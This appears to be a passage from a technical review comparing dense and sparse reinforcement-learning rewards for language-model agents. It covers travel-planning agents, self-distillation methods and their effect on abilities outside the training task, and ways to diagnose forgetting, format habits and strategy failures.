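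If the 7B agents of Wu and colleagues varied only as much as the steadiest of these, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. SUM and MACRO differ by 3.9 points in travel success, and two runs with identical rewards would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time. Starting from an SFT checkpoint may make runs steadier than this, but the claim that SUM is the best reward for planning at 7B has little support.

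The OOD scores in the Planner-R1 study varied much less. Their intervals range from ±0.1 to ±3.8 points, which suggests standard deviations between 0.1 and about 3. If a run's average on the search tests had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs would usually fall within about 4.2 points of each other. Chance could then explain the 2.0-point gap between SUM and SUCCESS, but not easily the 6.2-point gap between SUM and MACRO. The 1.5 points is a guess based on different models and tests, but it suggests that something about the SUM run at 7B hurt search, and that there is only weak evidence that SUM is worse than a simple pass mark.

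### Why the answers differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, and no experiment has changed these one at a time.

| | Qwen2.5-7B agents | Qwen3-8B agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model before RL | After SFT on travel transcripts | As released |
| Training requests | 1,000 | 180 |
| Rollouts in training | About 40,000 | 64,000 to 384,000 |
| Form of the plan | Prose | JSON |
| Tests outside travel | Wikipedia search questions | Planning, instructions, retail functions |
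| OOD scores by reward | Yes | No |
| Runs per reward | One reported | Five |

The amount of training cannot be the whole explanation. By step 3,000, the Qwen3-8B agents had generated nearly ten times as many rollouts as the Qwen2.5-7B agents and had trained on each request more than 260 times, compared with five. If long training on a narrow task were enough to cause the loss, the Qwen3-8B agents should have lost more. However, they were trained with half the learning rate and a tighter limit on increases in token probability, which could have offset some of the extra training.

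The starting point is a stronger candidate. Both teams measured the tax against the model just before RL, but those models had very different training histories. SFT on travel transcripts had just raised the Qwen2.5-7B model's search average from 18.1% to 41.9%. Under SUM, RL then undid 5.2 of those 23.8 points, or about a fifth. An ability learned in a short round of imitation may be easier to disturb than one built up over a released model's long training, and the Qwen3 agents had no such recent gain to lose. The 3B model weakens this explanation, since it also gained a lot from SFT (from 13.4% to 30.7%) and lost none of it.

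The choice of tests could matter just as much. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only knowledge questions, and Zhu and colleagues did not test fact-finding searches. Both results could therefore hold for the same agent. A model trained with SUM might follow instructions and call retail functions as well as before, or better, while answering fewer questions correctly from Wikipedia.

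## Dense rewards on other tasks

Outside travel planning, most of the evidence that dense rewards can damage other abilities comes from on-policy self-distillation, in which a model attempts a problem, then scores every token of its attempt after being shown the solution. Several teams found that this method reduced performance on other tasks more than GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward did, while another team found almost no reduction. Most of these experiments changed several things besides the density of the reward, and none repeated Wu and colleagues' comparison of partial-credit rewards.

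### How a model can grade its own tokens

Self-distillation uses one model in two roles. The student sees only the problem $x$ and writes an attempt $y$. The teacher is the same model, or a recent copy of it, with extra text $c$ in its prompt, such as a correct solution or the error messages from a failed program. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's attempt and, at each position, computes how probable every possible next token is, given the extra text. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

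$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, often as a KL divergence.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show that one version of this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward for each token:

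$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If seeing the solution raises a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the token receives a reward of +0.69. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.02, the reward is −2.30. Each token gets its own reward, so the feedback is as fine-grained as possible. Besides being denser than a pass mark, this reward draws on information in the solution that a pass mark does not contain, and nothing checks whether a favoured token helped the student.

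Two recipes recur in the experiments. SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization) shows the teacher a successful attempt by the student at the same problem, along with any error messages. OPSD (on-policy self-distillation) shows the teacher a reference solution from the dataset.

### Learning to sound certain

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, compared SDPO with GRPO on a set of about 14,000 mathematics problems. They tested the models on AIME24 and AMC23, two competitions whose problems were not in the training set. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, GRPO raised the AIME24 score from 54.7% to 56.0% and the AMC23 score from 89.3% to 91.1%. SDPO cut the AIME24 score by about 40% and the AMC23 score by about 15%. The losses were smaller when the teacher was shown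 only the final write-up of the solution, without the reasoning that led to it, but the model still ended below its starting checkpoint.

Kim and colleagues trace the losses to the suppression of words that express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "hmm". They had the same model attempt 100 fairly hard problems with and without the full solution in its prompt. Without the solution, it solved 30% of them, averaging 13,054 tokens and 182 of these words. With it, the model solved 98%, averaging 1,873 tokens and 9 of these words. A model that has the solution rarely needs such words, so as a teacher it gives them a low probability, and the student learns to drop them. But the student has to work without the solution, and expressing uncertainty often helps it catch mistakes.

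A further experiment supports this explanation. Kim and colleagues ran GRPO but gave every occurrence of ten uncertainty words an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct solutions. The solutions became shorter and the scores fell, though by less than under SDPO. Suppressing doubt is therefore harmful in itself. The smaller drop may mean that it is only part of the cause, or that the list missed many other ways of expressing doubt.

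The results for Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering, allow a comparison of SDPO and GRPO at nearly equal gains. When the teacher received only the final write-up, the two methods reached similar scores in training. On AIME24, however, the SDPO model got steadily worse while the GRPO model stayed roughly level. A difference in how much the two models had learned in training cannot explain this gap.

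The range of training problems also mattered. With 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and made solutions up to eight times shorter. But the fewer problems it trained on, the more its scores fell on AIME24 and MATH500, another mathematics test. Under GRPO, test scores rose with the number of training problems. A thousand travel requests that all call for the same kind of itinerary are also a narrow set, so solution-based token credit might be risky for training a travel-planning agent. However, all of these tests were in mathematics, so they provide little evidence about abilities as far from the training task as Wikipedia search is from travel planning.

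### Similar gains, different losses

The clearest cross-domain comparison is in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (October 2026). Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one of five domains for 200 steps with either SDPO or GRPO, then tested it on all five. Four domains consist of multiple-choice science questions, and the fifth asks the model to write a correct call to a software tool. The table gives changes from the original model in percentage points, averaged over four runs.

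| Training domain | SDPO, same domain | SDPO, other domains | GRPO, same domain | GRPO, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +22.0 | −12.8 | +20.5 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | +36.4 | −16.6 | +27.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials | +14.5 | −7.1 | +17.2 | +1.2 |
| Physics | +13.9 | −12.5 | +13.2 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | −4.4 | +0.9 | +8.4 | −2.1 |

In physics, SDPO and GRPO improved by almost the same amount, but SDPO had a tax of 12.5 points and GRPO had none. SDPO had no such tax in tool use, but it didn't improve at that task either, so tool use is not a clear exception. GRPO did improve at tool use and lost 2.1 points on other tasks, which shows that a sparse reward can also carry a tax.

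Some scores fell nearly to the level expected from guessing. After SDPO training on biology, the score on materials questions fell from 59.0% to 32.6%, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Corrected for guessing, the score fell from 45% to 10%. Adhinarta and colleagues do not separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, so a change in answer format could account for part of the drop.

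Adhinarta and colleagues also re-examined SDPO's reported advantage in programming. The original evaluation used the same problems for training and testing, and held back only half of each problem's test cases. When they held back whole problems instead, SDPO lowered Qwen3-8B's score on those problems by 2.5 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7. SDPO's drop is overfitting within the training task, so it doesn't count as an alignment tax.

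As earlier evidence that SDPO generalises poorly, they cite Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, who trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, science, tool use or coding and tested it on ten benchmarks. That study is often less damning than its title suggests. Averaging the eight benchmarks outside each training domain gives these changes from the untrained model:

| Training domain | GRPO | SDPO, fixed teacher |
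|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.7 | −0.9 |
| Science | +0.8 | +5.8 |
| Tool use | +0.4 | +5.1 |
| Coding | +0.3 | +3.1 |

SDPO showed an average tax only after training on mathematics. In the other three cases, it improved the model more than GRPO did. Part of the improvement came from AIME, where training on science questions raised the score from 32.7% to 55.6%. SDPO probably raised this score by shortening the model's reasoning, so that more solutions finished before reaching the length limit, since science questions are unlikely to have taught the model that much competition mathematics.

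The averages also don't show a consistent loss on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. SDPO lowered the score by between 1.3 and 4.2 points whatever the training domain, while GRPO never lowered it by more than 0.7. Wang and colleagues measured how similar the benchmarks' questions were to the training data and found that scores fell most at intermediate similarity and mostly improved on benchmarks that were very similar or very different. They suggest that training disturbs partly related skills without teaching anything useful for them. The pattern is tentative because there were so few combinations of training domain and test, but it is another reason to test on benchmarks with varying similarity to the training data.

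SDPO failed much more clearly when Wang and colleagues trained one model on all four domains in turn. GRPO raised the average over the ten benchmarks from 61.6 to 69.9. SDPO's average kept up with GRPO's through mathematics and science, reaching 67.0, then fell to 59.0 after tool use and 52.6 after coding. During the tool-use training, its score on one tool-use benchmark fell from 76.7% to 30.8%.

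A variant whose teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step collapsed during the third task, endlessly repeating the formatting command that had surrounded final answers in the mathematics and science tasks. This was a failure of format, so the scores don't measure how much knowledge the model still had. Something similar probably happened to Qwen3-4B-Instruct. After SDPO on mathematics, its score on a four-option knowledge test fell from 56.8% to 3.0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

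### Why these comparisons do not isolate density

Wang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SDPO than for GRPO. They also made one update per batch with SDPO, but split each batch into four smaller updates with GRPO. Higher learning rates tend to change a model more, so some of the extra forgetting might have appeared under any reward. They took the learning rates from the original SDPO work, whose settings Adhinarta and colleagues also followed, so the same problem may affect the October results.

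There is nevertheless a theoretical reason to expect a richer signal to move the model further than necessary. Suppose that the starting model $P_0$ succeeds with probability $z$ and that training should raise this to $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues show that the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, is

$$Q(y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\alpha}{z}\,P_0(y) & \text{if } y \text{ succeeds} \\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\alpha}{1-z}\,P_0(y) & \text{if } y \text{ fails} \end{cases}$$

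If success rises from 20% to 60%, every successful response becomes three times as likely and every failed one half as likely, while the relative likelihoods within each group stay the same. A teacher that has seen one particular solution also favours its method and wording over equally good alternatives. Wang and colleagues prove that any such preference adds KL divergence without raising the success rate.

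The same argument applies to partial credit, although the paper does not discuss it. A reward that scores a near miss above a worse failure also changes the relative probabilities of the failures, which a pass-or-fail reward gives no reason to do. However, the formula describes an ideal, and GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward may not reach it. The paper also assumes, but does not prove, that a larger KL divergence leads to more forgetting.

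### Changing how many tokens get credit

Two of Wang and colleagues' smaller experiments come closer to testing density, because they kept the method the same and changed which tokens counted in training. In one, they randomly ignored some tokens when training the variant with the moving teacher.

| Share of tokens scored | Change outside mathematics, after mathematics | Average of ten benchmarks, after three tasks |
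|---|---|---|
| 100% | −2.0 | 0.05 |
| 75% | −2.7 | 1.9 |
| 25% | −1.4 | 23.5 |

Scoring a quarter of the tokens damaged the model less than scoring all of them, especially after three tasks, but the average of 23.5 was still far below the starting 61.6. After mathematics alone, the differences were small, and the run that scored 75% of the tokens did worst. Without repeated runs, these figures are weak evidence that density itself adds to the damage. They are better evidence that a bad reward signal still does harm when applied to fewer tokens.

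The other experiment made the reward denser. For models that reason before answering, SDPO in this study normally scored only the answer, but the denser version also scored the reasoning. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trained on mathematics, this lowered the AIME score from 56.4% to 38.1% and worsened the average change outside mathematics from −0.9 to −1.7 points. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, it raised the AIME score from 51.3% to 54.6% and improved the average change outside mathematics from −0.8 to +2.4 points, close to GRPO's +2.8.

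The same increase in density harmed one model on both counts and helped another on both. Wang and colleagues argue that the effect depends on how reliably the extra tokens indicate success. Reasoning about a hard mathematics problem contains false starts and habits of phrasing that have little to do with success, whereas the reasoning before a tool call is short and follows a fixed structure. Consistent with this, when Qwen3-4B-Thinking was trained on tool use, scoring the reasoning raised its result on a tool-calling benchmark from 76.0% to 80.6%, but its scores on GPQA and a general-knowledge test fell by three to four points. For a travel agent, the equivalent question is whether each rule in the reward indicates a better plan.

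### What the teacher passes on

Self-distillation's effects may depend less on the solution the teacher sees than the method's design implies. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, studied OPSD in models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one test they gave the teacher only the final answer, which was deliberately wrong in some runs. Qwen3-1.7B scored 34.0% on competition mathematics before training, 39.9% after training with correct answers and 42.2% with wrong ones, so the improvement cannot have depended on the answers being correct.

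Much of what the student learned was a style of reasoning. Qwen3 models can think at length before answering or answer directly. When only the student thought, the average score of three Qwen3 models fell from 53.5% to 36.6%. When only the teacher thought, the students' score without thinking rose from 15.8% to 19.6%. Adhinarta and colleagues found a larger gain in Qwen3-8B, whose score without thinking rose from 19.3% to 33.1% when a thinking teacher saw the reference solution, and to 44.6% when the teacher saw no solution.

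This makes it harder to attribute the losses to density. A student that copies a confident, brief style at every token could get worse at other tasks because of the style, even if the same amount of feedback with different content would have done no harm. An ordinary rule-based reward does not transmit style this directly, so the size of the losses under self-distillation is a poor guide to the effects of partial credit.

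The self-distillation signal is also unusually consistent. Adhinarta and colleagues compared each method's updates with the direction GRPO would take on held-out problems. On programming tasks with Qwen3-8B, the cosine similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. Yet SDPO's updates varied far less from run to run. This fits the earlier suspicion about partial credit, that consistent updates in a slightly wrong direction may be more likely than noise to cause lost abilities. But the reference direction itself came from GRPO, so the comparison may favour GRPO, and for Qwen3-14B the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error.

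Li and colleagues also compared OPSD with GRPO, using the same problems in the same order for 50 steps. The results were close, with OPSD slightly ahead on mathematics for the 1.7B model (38.0% against 37.1%) and behind for the 8B model (60.8% against 63.4%, from a starting score of 64.1%). For the 1.7B model, OPSD needed 0.66 GPU-hours and GRPO 114. Singh and colleagues found the opposite for per-step rewards based on repeated sampling, so the compute needed for token-level credit depends heavily on how it is calculated. The mathematics and coding models were tested in the domains they trained on, so these figures cannot show an alignment tax.

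### Self-distillation without the loss

Shenfeld and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool calls or medical questions, showing the teacher an expert's answer to each training problem. They measured the average change on six general benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and coding.

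| Trained on | New task, before and after self-distillation | General benchmarks, self-distillation | General benchmarks, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 → 70.2 | −1.0 | −12.1 |
| Tool use | 42.9 → 70.6 | −0.1 | −9.5 |
| Medicine | 30.1 → 40.2 | −0.1 | −5.3 |

After chemistry training with self-distillation, the instruction-following score fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, but gains in coding and common-sense reasoning offset much of this loss in the average. Self-distillation still preserved far more of the model's other abilities than SFT did. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on all three tasks in turn, self-distillation also preserved the earlier skills, whereas SFT lost them.

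SFT also gives feedback on every token, but on someone else's text instead of the model's own attempts, so feedback of similar density can lead to very different losses on other tasks. The results from Shenfeld and colleagues show that token-level credit can be fairly safe, but they did not test GRPO or any other method with a sparse reward, so it is unclear whether a pass/fail reward would have been safer.

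The conflict with the October results is sharper than it first appears, because both teams drew their chemistry questions and tool-use tasks from the same collections. After chemistry training, one found a loss of 1.0 point and the other a loss of 16.6. Several differences could explain this:

- **The tests.** Adhinarta and colleagues tested neighbouring sciences and tool calls, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues used broad benchmarks that had little in common with chemistry. If Wang and colleagues are right that partly related skills suffer most, both results could be true of the same model.
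- **The amount of training.** Shenfeld and colleagues made one or two passes through the data and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score on the new task. Adhinarta and colleagues reported scores at step 200, and in their runs some of the scores on other domains had peaked early and then declined steadily.
- **The model.** Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not normally produce the long, hesitant reasoning that Kim and colleagues found SDPO suppressing, so it had less of it to lose.
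- **The teacher's extra text.** An expert's answer may guide the student differently from one of its own successful attempts, even if both are correct.

The learning rate is a weaker explanation for the losses. Shenfeld and colleagues tried values from half to five times the rate Wang and colleagues used for SDPO, so a high rate does not always cause heavy losses. Training also does not always make a reasoning model's responses much shorter. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B-Think on medical questions, its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, while its average response shortened only from 4,612 to 4,180 tokens.

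### Ranking scores, instruction checks and learned step scores

Rewards that grade the outcome are closer to the travel agents' partial credit. In *Rec-R1* (2025), Lin, Wang and Qian trained a language model to write input for a fixed recommendation or search system and rewarded it for the quality of the resulting ranking. NDCG, a common measure of ranking quality, is higher the nearer the relevant items are to the top. With one relevant product at position $k$, the score is $1/\log_2(k+1)$, so the reward is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.33 for seventh.

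The model kept its general abilities after this training, whereas SFT on the same kind of task impaired instruction following and reasoning. This is evidence that graded, task-specific rewards don't always cause a general loss, and it is consistent with the mostly stable scores of the Planner-R1 agents. But we can't tell from a comparison with SFT whether a sparser ranking reward, such as one point for first place and nothing otherwise, would have preserved more.

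*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applied RL to instructions with several constraints, using code to check constraints such as length and a reasoning model to judge those such as style. General benchmark scores stayed level or improved. Such a reward counts as dense if it averages the checks, but not if it requires all of them to pass. Scores from before and after training with one reward show only that a model can keep its general abilities through this training. Following instructions is also useful on many other tasks, so a reward for it is less narrow than one for valid itineraries.

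In an April 2026 study of data-analysis agents, learned process (per-step) rewards worked better than a reward for the final outcome alone and kept the model's entropy higher. Higher entropy means that a model spreads its probability over more possible tokens, so the agents' behaviour stayed more varied, which could help them keep exploring during training. This does not show that they kept their abilities on other tasks, since a model can vary its answers and still get them wrong.

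### What each comparison can show

The table separates comparisons of reward density from results for only one kind of training. OOD tests here include other domains and, for Kim and colleagues, mathematics competitions outside the training set.

| Study | Comparison | OOD tests and baseline | What it can show about density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | SDPO against GRPO | Mathematics competitions; starting checkpoint | Solution-based token credit can do worse than a pass mark, but the solution and the style it encourages also differ |
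| Adhinarta and colleagues | SDPO against GRPO, four runs each | Other sciences and tool use; starting checkpoint | The losses differ even at similar gains, though not necessarily because of density |
| Wang and colleagues, main results | SDPO against GRPO | Several domains; starting checkpoint | Little on its own, because the learning rates differ tenfold |
| Wang and colleagues, token experiments | SDPO with more or fewer tokens scored | Several domains; starting checkpoint | The closest test of density, with mixed results from single runs |
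| Li and colleagues | OPSD against GRPO on the same problems | None outside mathematics and coding; starting checkpoint | Effects within the training domain only |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Self-distillation against SFT | Six general benchmarks; starting checkpoint | Token-level credit need not cause a large loss, but there is no sparse reward for comparison |
| *Rec-R1* | Ranking reward against SFT | General abilities; starting checkpoint | A graded reward can preserve general abilities |
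| *VerIF* | Before and after RL on checked constraints | General benchmarks; starting checkpoint | Nothing about density without a second reward |
| Data-analysis agents | Process rewards against an outcome reward | Neither the task score nor the entropy measures OOD ability | An in-domain advantage for step scores |

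## Finding the cause of a loss

When an agent scores lower on other tasks after RL, the right remedy depends on the cause. Rewording the prompt may be enough if the agent has stopped putting its answers in the expected tags, but not if it has become worse at finding them. The five plausible causes are drift from the starting checkpoint, formatting habits, a strategy that fails on other tasks, selection among behaviours the model already had, and training for too long. Several can affect the same model. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with pass/fail rewards, so conclusions about dense rewards are inferences.

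### Drift from the starting model

A model uses the same parameters for every task, so an update that changes how it plans trips can also change how it answers questions. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts this damage. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, some with SFT and others with GRPO, which used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO left the average score on six general benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered it substantially.

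They then ran many more tests on a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the network could be equally accurate in many different ways. It had also learned to recognise clothing, and its losses on clothing measured forgetting. The best predictor was the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task:

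$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This KL divergence is computed on outputs sampled from the starting model $\pi_0$, whereas the penalty in GRPO uses outputs sampled from the model in training. It is large when the new model has almost stopped producing outputs that the starting model often produced. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL runs, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation.

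An oracle test by Shenfeld and colleagues provides stronger evidence than these correlations. They calculated which correct digit labels would change the network's outputs least, then used those labels for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with RL. SFT on outputs from an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Forgetting therefore depended more on the outputs the model learned to produce than on the training algorithm.

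They also prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a binary reward converges to the fully successful policy closest to the starting model. The proof does not cover graded rewards. A partial-credit reward that scores the same valid plans highest might lead to the same policy, but the 7B travel agents stopped short of full success, at about 60%. Before training reaches full success, partial credit can reduce performance outside the training task more than a binary reward does.

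Suppose 20% of a model's plans are valid, 40% are near misses and 40% are poor, and training raises the valid share to 60%. The KL divergence is 0.33 if the other two shares both halve to 20%, but 0.67 if training mostly removes the poor plans, leaving 35% near misses and 5% poor plans. So if drift causes the loss, a dense reward should do more damage whenever it moves the model further for the same gain. This can happen, as KL rose 30-fold under Singh and colleagues' heavily weighted per-step reward.

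*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that RL forgets less than SFT, but its results suggest that KL is a less reliable guide to forgetting. The paper trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, using a binary reward for RL. On the puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 60.4 points with GRPO and improved slightly on other tasks. With SFT on a larger model's answers, it gained 25.5 points on the puzzles and lost 36.4 on the other tasks.

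Their explanation concerns the model's distance from an ideal target $\pi^*$, instead of its distance from the starting checkpoint. SFT reduces one direction of the KL divergence and RL with a KL penalty reduces the other:

$$\text{SFT: } D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta), \qquad \text{RL: } D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

SFT must give probability to everything the target produces, while RL mainly has to avoid outputs that the target rarely produces. Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve, RL forgot slightly more than SFT, because the whole curve had to move. When the model had a separate curve for each, RL could move the new one and leave the old one largely intact. Even then, RL began to forget when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

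RL's advantage in the language models has been attributed to training on the model's own current outputs. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. The lack of a KL penalty in the travel experiments is therefore not enough to explain a loss.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why RL preserves old behaviour better than SFT. When the RL target explicitly includes the old behaviour, the best solution keeps some of it, while SFT on new data alone ends with none.

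Across the two smaller models, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, and most of it comes from the difference between SFT and RL. In the six GRPO runs, KL ranged from 0.4 to 70.6, yet no model lost more than 1.6 points, and the one with the highest KL improved by 0.6. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six results per combination of model and task. KL may therefore be of little use for comparing two RL runs that differ only in reward, which is the comparison that matters here.

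A developer can still test for drift with little compute. To estimate KL from the starting checkpoint, the developer samples a few hundred of its rollouts on the training prompts and computes the probability of the same text under each later checkpoint, counting only tokens the model generated and excluding tool results. The developer then plots the OOD loss against KL, with one curve for each reward. If the curves coincide, the dense reward did more damage only by moving the model further. If the dense reward does more damage at the same KL, the cause is what it changed in the model, and the other explanations become more useful.

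### Format and stopping habits

A model can learn a skill that works only on one kind of question. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to work out what characters in stories and conversations know or believe. The reward was 0.1 for the right format plus 1 for a correct answer, so it depended almost entirely on whether the answer was correct.

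On yes/no questions about false beliefs in conversations, accuracy rose from 27.0% to 91.5% after training. But when the researchers asked the model to list the characters in the same conversations who knew something or could answer a question, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 40.9%. That score averages two types of question. Accuracy fell from 48.0% to 38.3% on who could answer a question and rose from 38.0% to 43.4% on who had access to the information.

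The overall change was only about two points, so this is mostly a failure to transfer, not an alignment tax. The gain on yes/no questions may also overstate how much the model learned about beliefs. Before RL, the model scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was either repeatedly misled in the same way or giving answers the checker could not read. RL may have corrected only that fault.

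An agent's habits include when it stops searching. A travel plan needs flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, while a factual question may need one search. An agent trained on travel planning could keep searching until it hits a limit, or stop as soon as it has something to write. Wu and colleagues used overlong rollouts to calculate the other rollouts' advantages but left the overlong ones out of the training loss, so training never directly made an overlong rollout less likely.

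Dense rewards could strengthen these habits, because partial credit reinforces the right format even when every plan in a group is invalid. If this is the cause, the dense-reward agent should produce more unreadable, overlong or hasty answers than the sparse-reward agent, and correcting for them should close most of the gap.

The easiest check is to regrade saved answers with a tolerant parser and count each type of failure separately. The developer can then restate the required format in the prompt, and finally add a few worked examples. The starting checkpoint needs the same changes, because they may raise its score too. Suppose the starting checkpoint scores 42% and the trained agent 37%, and a better prompt raises these scores to 44% and 43%. The tax falls from five points to one, so the prompt recovers four-fifths of the loss. Comparing the agent's new score with the starting checkpoint's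 old one would wrongly suggest a gain.

### A strategy that fails elsewhere

A model that still formats its answers correctly may apply a method that worked in training to problems where that method fails. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built 179 visual tasks and games and trained models on one category or game at a time. Training on one of the six categories of single-step tasks usually raised scores on the others. Of the 30 scores outside the training category, five fell, three of them after training on geometry.

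| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Geometry | 5.3 | 11.9 |
| Geometry | Puzzles | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Geometry | Algorithmic tasks | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| FrozenLake | FrozenLake | 0.3 | 97.7 |
| FrozenLake | 2048 | 0.2 | −2.5 |

(Scores are multiplied by 100. Some games can give negative rewards.)

Meng and colleagues suggest that each kind of training taught a default strategy. Many geometry tasks ask for a single quantity that a model can estimate directly from the picture, whereas the algorithmic tasks require simulating a process step by step. In FrozenLake, a player crosses a grid while avoiding holes, which rewards cautious local moves. The number game 2048 requires planning across the whole board. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them. Several starting scores were also so low that small changes are hard to interpret.

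An experiment by Sarangi and Salam is more convincing because the format stayed the same. They used template-based stories with questions at four levels, from what one character believes to what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth believes. Training only on the most deeply nested questions raised accuracy on them from 34.2% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on the simplest ones from 65.8% to 35.0%. A model trained on the first three levels did best on the fourth, which it was not trained on, and worst on the first. A model that had learned to track beliefs should not find the simplest questions hardest, and the researchers conclude that this one had exploited patterns in the templates.

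Neither study varied reward density, but partial credit can reward strategies that an all-or-nothing score would not. Wu and colleagues describe a request for a trip to two cities in Michigan, without flights and with private rooms that allow parties. Their agent chose a city, found no suitable room there, and booked an unsuitable one instead of trying another city. If that was the plan's only fault, the plan would satisfy three of four hard constraints and score 2.75 out of 5 under SUM, 1 out of 3 under MACRO and 0 under SUCCESS. A similar habit in a search agent would be to answer from a poor search result instead of trying another query. The link between partial credit and these habits is speculative, since the researchers do not compare how often agents trained with different rewards behave this way.

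To check for a bad strategy, a developer can compare transcripts from the starting checkpoint and the trained agent on questions that only the starting checkpoint answers correctly. Useful counts include searches per question, new queries after a failed search, and wrong answers when the right one was in the retrieved text. The developer can also give the trained agent the starting checkpoint's search results. If it then answers correctly, its searching got worse. Otherwise, the problem is in how it reads or uses the results.

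### Selection among existing behaviours

RL can also make a model stop using an ability without removing it. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Gemma 3 1B. The researchers labelled each school science question with one of six letters, A to F, and used SFT to teach the model a mixture of 20 behaviours. In each behaviour, the model answered questions labelled with any of three letters and refused the rest.

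They then ran RL with a pass mark on questions labelled A, D and F. Accuracy on those questions rose to about 60%, while accuracy on B, C and E fell to zero. The labels were unrelated to the questions' difficulty, so the model still had the knowledge it needed. RL had selected the only behaviour in which the model answered questions with all three training labels, and in that behaviour it refused questions with the other three.

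A simpler version had only two behaviours, named Alice and Bob. As Alice, the model answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as Bob it did the opposite. RL on A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy on B questions from 40% to zero. When the researchers trained on B instead, the model behaved as Bob and refused questions labelled A.

Their mathematical model treats the language model as a mixture of fixed behaviours $\pi_i$ with weights $w_i$. If $r_i$ is the average reward of behaviour $i$ on the training tasks and $\eta_i$ is the adjustable parameter that sets its weight, gradient ascent gives

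$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\Big(r_i - \sum_j w_j r_j\Big)$$

A behaviour gains weight if it earns more reward than the mixture's average, regardless of how it performs on other tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every behaviour with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. Among equally rewarded behaviours, those that start out more common increasingly dominate. If chance gives different behaviours an early lead in different runs, OOD scores could vary even when training scores are similar.

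A sparse reward can therefore cause severe losses on its own. Changing the reward's density changes each $r_i$ and so may change which behaviour dominates, but the theory does not predict whether that behaviour will do better or worse on other tasks. This is consistent with the irregular results of the 7B travel agents, but almost any other pattern would be too, so those results are only weak evidence for the theory.

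The experiment is artificial, because the researchers planted the behaviours and marked the questions with explicit labels. The result is less likely to be a quirk of one setup, because similar results appeared with models of up to 27 billion parameters and with behaviours that differed in the language of their reasoning. But the researchers found it hard to combine several of these more realistic features in one experiment. Nobody has shown that a travel agent's SFT checkpoint contains separate behaviours of this kind.

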